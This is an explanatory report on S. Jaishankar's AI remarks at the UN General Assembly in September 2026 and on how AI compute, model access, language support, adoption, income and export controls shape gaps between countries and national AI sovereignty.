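# Jaishankar at the UN in September 2026: inclusive AI and national AI ecosystems

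## What Jaishankar said at the UN in September 2026

Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's Minister of External Affairs (foreign minister), led the country's delegation to the 81st session of the United Nations General Assembly in New York in September 2026. He spoke there about artificial intelligence (AI) on three occasions between 22 and 26 September. He warned that AI must not create new divides, and he asked developing countries to share the tools they build and to press for a voice in decisions. He also said that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem and that the risks need mitigating. Together these points amount to an Indian position on AI, but he made them to different audiences and was partly talking about different things.

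The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, holds its General Debate each September. Delegations give national statements in turn, with little debate and no votes. The 2026 round ran from 22 to 28 September. Jaishankar arrived on the Sunday before, according to The New Indian Express' *EAM Jaishankar discusses regional, global issues with foreign counterparts* (2026). India's state broadcaster had announced the Indian statement for the afternoon of 26 September in News On AIR's *EAM S Jaishankar to address annual high-level session of UNGA* (2026). Ministers also hold side meetings during the week, and two of his three AI appearances were at such meetings. At the UN, India claims to speak for the Global South, the loose group of mostly developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

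An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data. Training sets the model's parameters, a long list of numbers that determine what it produces. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that others can download, run and adapt it. A national AI ecosystem consists of the chips, data centres, energy, data, models, skilled people, applications and rules with which a country makes and uses AI. A country has sovereign AI to the extent that it keeps effective control over one or more of these layers. An AI divide is a gap between countries in access to AI, in the ability to build it, or in the income and influence it brings.

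India's UN mission published the full text of Jaishankar's 2025 address. For his 2026 remarks, this report relies on two Indian news agencies, ANI and IANS, and on his X posts as the agencies quote them. The agencies' direct quotations are the closest thing to a transcript, and some of the most striking phrases in the headlines do not appear in them.

### 22 September: the Global South meeting

On the day the General Debate opened, Jaishankar chaired the High-Level Meeting of Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends, which India had convened. Most of his remarks there were not about AI. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026) reports that he appealed for solidarity and raised chokepoints in supply chains, finance and connectivity; the safety of commercial shipping; grain and fertiliser supplies; fair trade practices; the right to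 industrialise, which he said nobody must deny; and the need to depend less on the North for technology. He also said that AI must remain "human-centric" and that members should "share indigenous-developed tools and frameworks" for the benefit of the group.

He gave little detail about either request and did not specify the tools. In his 2025 address he had praised India's digital public infrastructure (shared systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services). In the same paragraph he had offered India's "experiences and tools" to other countries, so it is reasonable to guess that he meant systems of that kind, but the words could equally mean AI models, data sets or rulebooks.

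Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026) opens with a paraphrase of Jaishankar's warning that the transformation AI is bringing about must not create new divides. Hindustan Times put the warning in its headline, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). The phrase "new divides" can cover different problems that call for different remedies. A country whose citizens all use foreign chatbots has no great gap in access, but it may have a very large gap in income and influence.

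Jaishankar said that the Global South finds itself "in the front row of the global crisis" and "in the back row of decision-making". This was a general complaint about international institutions, not a remark about AI specifically. The New Indian Express' *‘Global South in front row of global crisis, back row of decision-making’* (2026) reports it alongside a demand for UN reform and an observation that bodies from a different era still reflect that era's power structures. He also complained that, just when countries needed multilateralism, they had "witnessed its dismantling".

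The connection with AI comes from Outlook India, which reported that Jaishankar urged Global South countries to use the platforms they already have to highlight their concerns, so that AI governance does not sideline them. This is a modest request, since it involves no new AI body or guaranteed seats. The magazine mentioned it alongside the Call for Control, an appeal for oversight of frontier models that the leaders of Norway and Finland had launched the day before.

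### 25 September: the session with Greece

Jaishankar next discussed AI at a session on peace and security that focused on the sea, which he co-chaired with the Greek foreign minister, George Gerapetritis. The session almost certainly took place on Friday 25 September. *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI risks, maritime security at UN*, an ANI report carried by Milwaukee Sun, says he spoke on Friday, New York time. IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026) dates his post about the session to Saturday, but India is nine and a half hours ahead of New York in September, which accounts for the difference.

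At a meeting on maritime security, Jaishankar called for using what AI offers while anticipating its consequences and acting to "mitigate its risks". He wanted to allow innovation while staying alert to security. The dangers he then listed concerned vessels, communication networks, undersea infrastructure and increasingly autonomous systems at sea. The fourth part of the Indian position, mitigating risks, therefore comes from remarks about maritime security and is weak evidence of India's view on frontier models in general.

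In the same post, Jaishankar cited "the New Delhi Declaration" for its emphasis on democratic access to AI resources and on secure and trustworthy systems. IANS identifies this as the declaration of the 18th summit of BRICS, the group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. But the AI Impact Summit, the international AI meeting that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, also ended with a New Delhi Declaration, according to UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address*. The post, as the agencies quote it, does not make clear which one he meant.

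### 26 September: the address to the Assembly

*EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026), an ANI report published by webindia123, is the longest record of the national statement. Jaishankar recalled the February summit and described AI as "a transformational driver" for human empowerment, prosperity and solving problems at the scale of whole populations. He said India believed in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system" through its own models and deployment strategies, "consistent with its national goals and priorities". He added that AI would be part of what India offers the Global South in its partnerships.

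The right Jaishankar described belongs to nations, which leaves out companies and peoples without a state. It covers the whole AI ecosystem, but the only parts he named were models and deployment strategies. He did not mention chips, data centres or energy. He also did not mention rules, unless "deployment strategies" includes them.

He also left open what the right requires of others. It could mean only that other governments must not interfere, for instance by withholding chips or imposing a single set of rules. It could also mean that someone must help countries without compute, since a right to develop models is of little use to them otherwise. His remark about partnership is closer to the second reading, though the help would be something India chooses to offer, and he did not describe it as a duty of rich countries.

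Jaishankar criticised the misuse of AI in a different passage, on the troubles of the Global South. He said its countries face a "4F crisis" of food, fuel, fertiliser and finance, while a "Super El Nino" (an unusually strong episode of the Pacific warming that disturbs weather and harvests), fertiliser shortages and obstacles to moving grain add to the alarm. He also said that non-market practices and "market denial" undermine their right to industrialise. Technology should have brought hope, he said, but has become "a source of anxiety". He added, "Misuse of AI is sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect."

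He gave no example of the misuse. He probably meant prejudice between peoples and cultures more than, say, a credit-scoring program that treats applicants unfairly, because he paired bias with respect and argued in the same speech that a "cultural rebalancing" should follow the economic and political ones. This is a loose inference from the surrounding text.

Jaishankar's complaint about industry helps to explain his claim about AI ecosystems. At the meeting on 22 September, he had asked for trade practices that do not turn developing countries into "mere consumers". A country that buys all its AI from abroad is such a consumer. On this reading, the right to shape an AI ecosystem extends the older demand that developing countries should be free to make things as well as buy them.

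Jaishankar ended his address by discussing the world order. In IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), he describes a world "well on our way" to multipolarity, in which the arrangements of 1945 are giving way, and insists that decision-making cannot exclude "large sections of humanity". The agency notes that he made no specific proposal for reform "in the remarks provided", which suggests its reporter worked from a written text. India would be among the first to gain from a wider say in decisions, although that does not weaken the case for one. It has long sought a permanent seat on the Security Council, and in July Jaishankar launched its candidature for an elected seat in 2028–29, according to the mission's *India UN Brief July 2026* (2026).

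### His words and the agencies' words

The phrases "national control" and "sovereign AI models" come from IANS headlines, the latter from *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Neither "control" nor "sovereign" appears in the agencies' direct quotations of Jaishankar on AI. IANS also reports him saying that countries should choose their models "rather than follow a single path", but this is a paraphrase, and ANI's longer quotation contains nothing like it.

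A government can shape its AI ecosystem without controlling it. If it adapts a foreign open-weight model to local languages and runs it on rented compute, it has shaped its ecosystem according to its own priorities, but it doesn't control the chips and may not control the data centre. "National control" can also suggest a state that commands its AI companies, which Jaishankar did not raise. IANS makes a smaller error by softening his warning about misuse, which it reports "could" sharpen bias, whereas in ANI's quotation the harm is already happening.

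"Sovereign" is still a fair description of Indian policy, though not of his sentence, because India's written priorities for the session include national sovereignty. *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, by the Permanent Mission of India, its embassy to the UN, says that India will follow MANAV on AI. The acronym, which is also the Hindi word for "human", stands for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI.

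The mission does not define these terms or say which takes priority when two of them conflict, as national sovereignty and accountable governance easily might. In New York, Jaishankar focused on access and, in substance, sovereignty. Accountability came up only at the session with Greece.

According to a later paragraph of the same paper, India will argue for the "primacy of Member States" in building an inclusive and diverse AI framework, will continue to give attention to local AI innovations, especially for the Global South, and will press for transparency and equity at the 2027 session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states. Primacy of member states means that governments come before companies and civil society. Two paragraphs later, the Permanent Mission of India supports "the multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance", in which governments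 share the work with companies, engineers and civic groups, but it does not explain why AI should be governed differently.

### What changed since 2025

A year earlier, AI had taken up three sentences of the national statement. In the *Statement by External Affairs Minister, Dr. S. Jaishankar at the General Debate* (2025), he told the Assembly that AI held particular promise for development, that India meant to "harness it responsibly for human welfare", and that inclusion and impact would be the watchwords of the coming summit. He did not mention a right or misuse, and he proposed no AI partnership with the Global South. UN News' *‘The UN is in a state of crisis’* (2025) opened with his criticism of a "gridlocked" organisation.

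Jaishankar had already made much of the 2026 argument in 2025, in passages about other subjects. He had listed "heightened technology control" among the world's economic problems. He had named self-reliance as the first of three concepts that guide India, and had promised that "Bharat will always maintain its freedom of choice" (Bharat is the country's name in Hindi). He had also said that India helped its neighbours meet their needs for food, fuel, fertiliser and finance. In 2026 he took the freedom that India had claimed for itself, applied it to AI, and extended it to every nation.

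The attention to risk is less new than a comparison of the two addresses suggests. Three days before the 2025 speech, Sibi George (2025), an official in Jaishankar's ministry, reminded the Security Council in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's appeal for AI governance and standards that deal with risks and build trust. George also stressed how far countries depend on one another. Jaishankar did not mention this interdependence in his sentence about the right of each nation, and this difference is perhaps more telling than the extra speaking time.

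### AI in the rest of the General Debate

Jaishankar was one of many speakers who raised AI. Closing the debate on 28 September, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had spoken about it, up from five four years earlier. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), a reprint from UN News, puts the number of speakers at 194, so about two thirds of them mentioned AI, more than raised climate change or human rights. The growth looks somewhat larger because the September 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a detailed proposal.

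IANS reported similar demands from several other governments. Laos wanted AI to respect national development priorities. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, objected to a future in which the Global South hosts the data centres "while decisions about AI are made elsewhere". He also raised the water, energy and land that those centres use, which the agencies' reports of Jaishankar's address do not mention. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, shared the worry about dependence on technologies and rules from abroad, but argued that national legislation alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border.

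## How AI can widen gaps between countries

In the reported remarks, Jaishankar gave no figures for his warning about new divides. AI could create them through at least five channels: where compute is and who owns it, who is allowed to use the strongest models, how well models work in different languages, how many people use them, and which countries earn the income. At the moment, these are not moving together.

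### Where the compute is and who owns it

Companies building large AI data centres look for reliable power, good network links and customers who can pay. Countries that already have these get the first data centres, and engineers, suppliers and further data centres tend to follow. People elsewhere rent compute from abroad. This usually works well enough, but they pay in foreign currency, another country's law may apply to their data, and the provider or its government can cut them off.

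*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) argues that the reliability of electricity often determines where the big technology companies are willing to invest. It describes fairly stable grids in North Africa, South Africa and Kenya, and daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa. Even South Africa has had scheduled power cuts, though it still has 64 data centres, compared with 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt. These counts include all data centres, many of which probably contain few AI chips. African companies and researchers have long had to rely on cloud services (computing rented over the internet) in Europe or the United States.

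Electrical power is a better measure of scale, because AI chips use so much of it. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up the capacity of the data centres it identifies as AI-oriented. In 2024 the total was 13.8 gigawatts (GW), of which the United States had 9.2 GW, or 67%. Under the expansion plans that companies have disclosed, the total would reach 48.5 GW by 2030, with 35.3 GW, or 73%, in the United States. The ten largest national markets would have 93%, leaving about 3.4 GW for all other countries combined.

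Under these plans the American share rises, but capacity in the rest of the world also grows, from 4.6 GW to 13.2 GW. Whether this counts as a widening gap depends on what a country wants the compute for. A health ministry that wants to run an existing model needs a certain amount of compute, and more will be available, whereas a company that wants to train a frontier model has to keep up with its rivals, so shares matter more to it.

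The same projection gives China only 2.5 GW in 2030, which looks much too low. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* puts the United States and China together at 86% of data-centre capacity, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the United States alone at roughly half, which would leave China with about a third. Those figures include ordinary data centres, so the comparison is rough. The most likely explanation for the low projection is that Chinese companies disclose less about their plans.

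Companies also drop or delay announced projects, so the 73% is a better guide to where American companies plan to build than to the world's compute in 2030.

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) similarly places over 90% of the leading firms' projected AI compute in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific. The Asia–Pacific category is too broad to be much use for comparing countries, since it groups Japan with far poorer ones.

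A country can host a data centre without controlling it. In *人工智能计算主权* (a Chinese posting of their paper on compute sovereignty), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and where the chips come from. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford count of 132 hubs with AI compute, 26 of them in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. South Africa was the only African country where customers could rent AI compute from a public cloud, and Brazil was the only South American one. According to Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty*, which also draws on the Oxford research, 34 countries host any public AI compute and 24 have enough to train models. American and Chinese companies manage 90% of this compute.

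South Africa does well on the first level because it has AI compute on its soil, but badly on the second because Microsoft and Amazon run major cloud sites there.

The Oxford researchers counted sites regardless of size, and their focus on public clouds leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. The United States has a fifth of the world's hubs by this count, one fewer than the EU, but two thirds of AI capacity when measured by power. The count is therefore much more useful for finding countries with no hubs than for comparing countries that have them.

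Lehdonvirta told ITPro that countries which produce compute could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had. The comparison is only partly right, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, which gives it more immediate leverage than an oil supplier has. But a country with enough money can buy chips and build a data centre, whereas it can't create oil deposits. An open-weight model it has already downloaded also keeps working after a dispute with the supplier.

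Rich countries can also be dependent in this way. According to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, Britain hosts a good deal of compute, but overseas companies own or control much of it. The main divide in ownership separates the United States and China from nearly every other country.

### Who may use the strongest models

AI companies normally want as many customers as they can get, but when a model can do serious harm, its developer may choose who gets it. Those with access then have a head start over everyone else.

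In April 2026, the American company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. In June, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

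An organisation given access can repair its systems before attackers have a comparable tool, while others must wait. A developer that selects organisations by how widely their software is used will tend to favour countries with large software companies, above all the United States, even if it ignores nationality. A bank in Lagos or Dhaka that runs its own software gains nothing when an American company repairs a different program.

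The bank does gain, however, when they run the same program. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, including open-source code that much of the internet runs on. Once the maintainers publish a fix, anyone can install it. The figure is the company's own, and it counts flaws that defenders found, some of which may not have been fixed.

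Equal access would not clearly have been better for the excluded countries. A general release in April would also have given the model to attackers, and countries with few security specialists would have been among the easier targets. The excluded countries have a stronger complaint that a private company in one country decided whom to protect first.

The exclusion was short for most purposes but has lasted longer for security work. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. When the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research still had to apply for access.

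Two months can be a long time in computer security, though it is short compared with the time it takes to build a national computing industry. According to the Oxford Martin School, a House of Commons committee has warned that even friendly governments might not share technology with Britain. Countries with weaker ties to Washington have more reason to worry about being denied access.

### How well models work in different languages

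Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge developers by the token. A program called a tokeniser splits the text, keeping common strings whole and breaking up rare ones. Developers build the tokeniser from a sample of text. If most of that sample is English, it often keeps English words whole but splits Hindi or Amharic words into several tokens.

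Suppose a question to a clinic's chatbot and its answer take 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in the local language. At two dollars per million tokens, the exchange costs 0.2 cents in English and 0.6 cents in the local language. A government that answers a hundred million questions a year would pay $600,000 instead of $200,000. A model that can hold 200,000 tokens at once has room for 200 such exchanges in English but only 66 in the local language. The local-language answer also takes longer to appear, because the model produces it token by token.

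A developer can lower the ratio by building the tokeniser from a sample with more text in the language concerned. That cuts the cost and frees working memory even if the price per token stays the same.

AI models' answers have improved in at least some languages. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) tracks models' scores on a test with the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Its most detailed figures are for Japanese, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 percentage points lower than in English and GPT-4o nine points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

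Japanese is a favourable case because Japan is a rich country whose large publishing industry has produced a great deal of text. The 14-language test includes only two of the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, Hindi and Bengali. The average score can also rise while the score for the weakest language stays low, and a knowledge test shows little about whether a model can understand a farmer's question spoken in dialect.

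Language seems to affect how many people use AI. Microsoft found lower use in countries where most people speak languages with little digital text, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Since then, the share of people using AI in Laos has risen by 31% in less than a year, one of the fastest increases anywhere. Microsoft thinks better language support is an important cause of the growth across Asia, and notes that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. The timing fits this explanation, but other things changed in those months too, such as new national AI policies taking effect in Japan.

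The gap in quality is narrowing quickly for some major languages, but there is much less evidence on the smaller languages of India and Africa.

### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular comparison of AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. The company starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Its figures for the second quarter of 2026 came out in the week Jaishankar gave his warning and covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the main results.

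| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first three rows are from Microsoft and the last from RYT9; the ratios follow from their figures.

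Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", shows that the gap in AI use between two groups of countries is widening in percentage points. The ratio between them has hardly changed, because use has grown at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups.

The gap in AI use between two countries can widen even when use is growing fast in both. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people using AI rose by 43% in South Korea, from about 26% to 37%, and by 36% in Thailand, from about 9% to 12%. The gap between them grew from 17 percentage points to 25.

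When a technology spreads, the percentage-point gap in use between countries usually widens at first, then narrows as the leaders run out of new users. The widening so far is therefore weak evidence of a permanent divide, but the Global South still faces a long delay. In mid-2026, AI use there was well below the Global North's early 2025 level, and at the recent pace it would take more than two years to catch up to it.

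Much of the gap in AI use seems to come from an older divide in internet access. According to figures Microsoft cites, 90.1% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. This is a rough calculation, because the two sets of figures cover different years and age groups. Cheaper or better models would do little for people who are offline.

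The measure has other weaknesses. It counts someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as a programmer who uses one all day. Many people in poorer countries go online only by phone, where Microsoft has less data of its own, so the estimates for those countries depend more on the adjustments. The measure also counts people and gives no comparable figure for companies.

Countries within each group differ widely from the group's average. Twelve of the fifteen fastest-growing economies on Microsoft's list are in Asia, including Mongolia, Vietnam and Cambodia, and none is in Africa. The United Arab Emirates leads the world with 73.3%. The United States, despite its many data centres, ranked 21st in the first quarter with 31.3%.

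Anthropic's figures, unlike Microsoft's, measure how much people use a product. In September 2025 Anthropic introduced an index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia came first in the June 2026 edition, with a score above six.

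This gap has widened slightly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the top 20 countries' share of Claude use, adjusted for population, rose from 45% to 48% between August 2025 and February 2026. The index covers only Claude, which is popular among programmers, so it partly measures where programmers work. It also excludes people in places like Jakarta who use free rivals.

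A late start could put a country at a lasting disadvantage if people get better at using AI with practice. Anthropic compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, and about four points more likely after adjusting for the task, model, country and other factors. Claude itself judged which conversations were successful. The result is consistent with learning by practice but does not establish it, because early users may simply be more skilled, and people who found Claude useless had left before the researchers could count them.

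### Which countries earn the income

A country's share of the income from AI depends on who sells the finished product as well as on who built the model. Suppose a pharmacist in Nairobi subscribes to an American chatbot. Most of the fee goes to the developer, which spends part of it on cloud services and chips, mostly from American companies. If the pharmacist instead buys a stock-control app from a Kenyan company built on the same chatbot, part of the price stays in Kenya as wages, profit and tax.

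*Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue exceeded $331 billion in the year to June 2026, and that revenue from Azure, its cloud computing platform, passed $100 billion. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* puts the largest cloud providers' share of the world market at 65%.

These are poor measures of AI income by country. The cloud companies do not separate AI from their older services, which probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue. According to the same paper, it is also unclear how the location of data centres relates to the profits that American subsidiaries report, partly because the units of a multinational set the prices they charge one another. A data centre in Malaysia or Brazil may add a little or a lot to the host country's recorded income. American companies clearly collect much of the money, but these figures cannot show whether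 the national shares are becoming more or less equal.

A country can also benefit from AI without earning income from selling it. The *Public Benefit Report* describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A situation report that used to take up to a day now takes less than an hour. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Neither country needed its own model or data centre. But Anthropic selected these examples, and in both cases an international organisation supplied the staff who knew what to ask for.

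### Falling prices and free models

The best argument against Jaishankar's warning is that any given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time. If prices keep falling, almost everyone will eventually be able to afford an ability that only rich customers can afford today. Many chatbots also have free versions.

Free access should matter most where people have little money or cannot easily pay a foreign company. It can narrow the gap in use but not the gap in ownership, because users still depend on a foreign supplier unless they download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

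The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing countries can gain most from "small AI", meaning affordable models for particular tasks that they adapt to local languages and needs, and that they should not try to build frontier models. If this is right, the concentration of compute matters less than it seems, because a crop-disease detector does not need a gigawatt of power. But the article also lists weak electricity, connectivity, skills, management and institutions among the obstacles countries face, and a lower price per token does not fix these problems.

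Falling prices make last year's AI abilities cheap, but the newest models stay expensive. Last year's model may be enough for a school that wants a tutor in Swahili, but for a company competing with foreign rivals, or a government defending its networks against them, being a year behind can be as bad as having no AI at all.

### Gaps within countries

Inequality within a country can grow even as the country catches up with others. The first people to use AI in a poor country are rarely typical of its population. Anthropic notes that Claude users in poorer countries sometimes do more complex work with it than users in rich ones, because most users there are still early adopters with technical jobs. In January, Anthropic (2026) found that the share of use for coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest income per person, while people in rich countries used it most for personal matters.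 Students and programmers are likely to be better educated than their neighbours and to read English more easily.

The United States has such gaps too. Texas, Virginia and Tennessee had just over half of the country's AI data-centre capacity in 2024. But use is becoming more even. The five states with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 30% of population-adjusted use in August 2025 and 24% six months later. Anthropic estimates that at this rate the states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its previous estimate of two to five. American states share a language, a currency and a fairly reliable electricity supply, and people can move freely between them. Countries generally lack these advantages, and use of Claude became less equal between them over the same six months.

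## What a country needs to shape its own AI

There is little legal dispute over the right that Jaishankar claimed. No treaty forbids a government to train a model, adapt someone else's or decide how its hospitals use one, and the proposals for common limits concern only the most capable models. The practical difficulty is that a country needs chips, electricity, data and engineers, and it usually gets some of them from abroad, where a company or a government can refuse to supply them.

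### Chips

Control over chips can mean designing them, manufacturing them, owning them or just having a dependable contract to use them. No country makes the most advanced AI chips by itself. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with Dutch machines, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. So for nearly every government, control means owning or renting chips that others have made.

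American export rules affect much of this chain because they also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened them on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores licence requirements for groups of countries that Washington already treated as security risks, including China. Because BIS fears that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will divert chips, the rule also adds those five countries, but not India.

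A licence requirement still allows sales, but the buyer has to wait for American officials to decide. The rule exempts qualifying buyers in the five countries if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. At the General Debate two months earlier, Malaysia's foreign minister had said that developing countries must become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", IANS reported. The rule pushes Malaysia towards hosting other people's machines, the kind of role he objected to.

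Another part of the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a rating of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

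This part also covers later changes of use. If a Kenyan company buys 2,000 such chips for local customers and two years later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm, it needs an American licence. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, and that the United States still wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

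For most other countries, the rule is looser than what the Biden administration planned. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with several tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, but took another eighteen months to replace it. BIS is accepting comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027 and may change the rule again. A government planning a data centre that takes three years to build cannot know which rules will apply when the chips are due to arrive.

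Chips already installed keep working whatever the US government decides, but they need spare parts and software updates, and most owners replace them after about five years.

### Data centres, energy and data

A foreign company can run a data centre inside a country's borders. The government has more control if a domestic company or public body owns the machines, employs the people who operate them and answers only to local courts. A foreign operator can close a customer's account, or its home government can force it to. Electricity is more often under domestic control, but many countries import the fuel, and a weak grid can stop a data centre even without foreign interference.

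Control over data means having enough text, speech and records in the country's own languages, and deciding who else may use them. Anyone can copy most of the public web, but little of it is in smaller languages. Broadcasters, ministries and publishers hold much of the other material in those languages. A foreign supplier can't easily cut off data that a country holds. The more common problems are that nobody has digitised the data, or that a foreign company collects it and gives little back. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori and uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

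### Models

A government fully controls a model if it has the parameters, is legally allowed to change them and has the chips to run the model. If it only pays to send questions to a model in someone else's data centre, the owner or the owner's government can cut off access.

In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to it and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. To be sure of complying, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

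The Commerce Department dropped the restriction on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in return Anthropic had promised to look for security problems and fix them, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use older or rival models, so most probably suffered little. But the order depended on the user's nationality, so it made no difference where a customer's data was stored. The November chip rule removed a separate legal category for exports of model parameters, though it is unclear whether this would prevent another such order.

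China, the other main source of strong models, proposed its own export controls on 16 October. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among the 40 in the draft. The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26. The banned technologies include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) used in defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision is routine and not directed at any particular country.

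The restricted group would include most of China's strongest models. 荣 (2026) explains in a Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, that a model's core technology falls into this group if training took at least 10^26 operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable. But foreigners could keep using such models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and the draft exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but both are exempt because their developers have published the parameters.

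The draft does restrict installing an unpublished model in a data centre abroad. A government that wants to run a strong closed Chinese model on its own machines, under its own law, would need Beijing's permission. It is also uncertain how future open-weight releases would be treated, since the exemption protects only what is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which would still give officials a say.

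### People, applications and rules

Engineers can emigrate, and sometimes a whole company goes with them. Manus, which developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for at least $2 billion. 荣 recounts that Chinese regulators forbade the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it would stay independent. Few governments could have stopped the sale of a company that had already left, and those that try may also prompt other founders to leave earlier.

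A country can gain some control cheaply through applications. A health ministry that commissions its own appointment system can have it built to work with several models, and replace one that becomes too expensive or disappears. If the ministry buys a finished foreign product, the vendor chooses the model. Much of what Jaishankar called "deployment strategies" probably consists of choices like this one, which depend more on competent officials than on chips.

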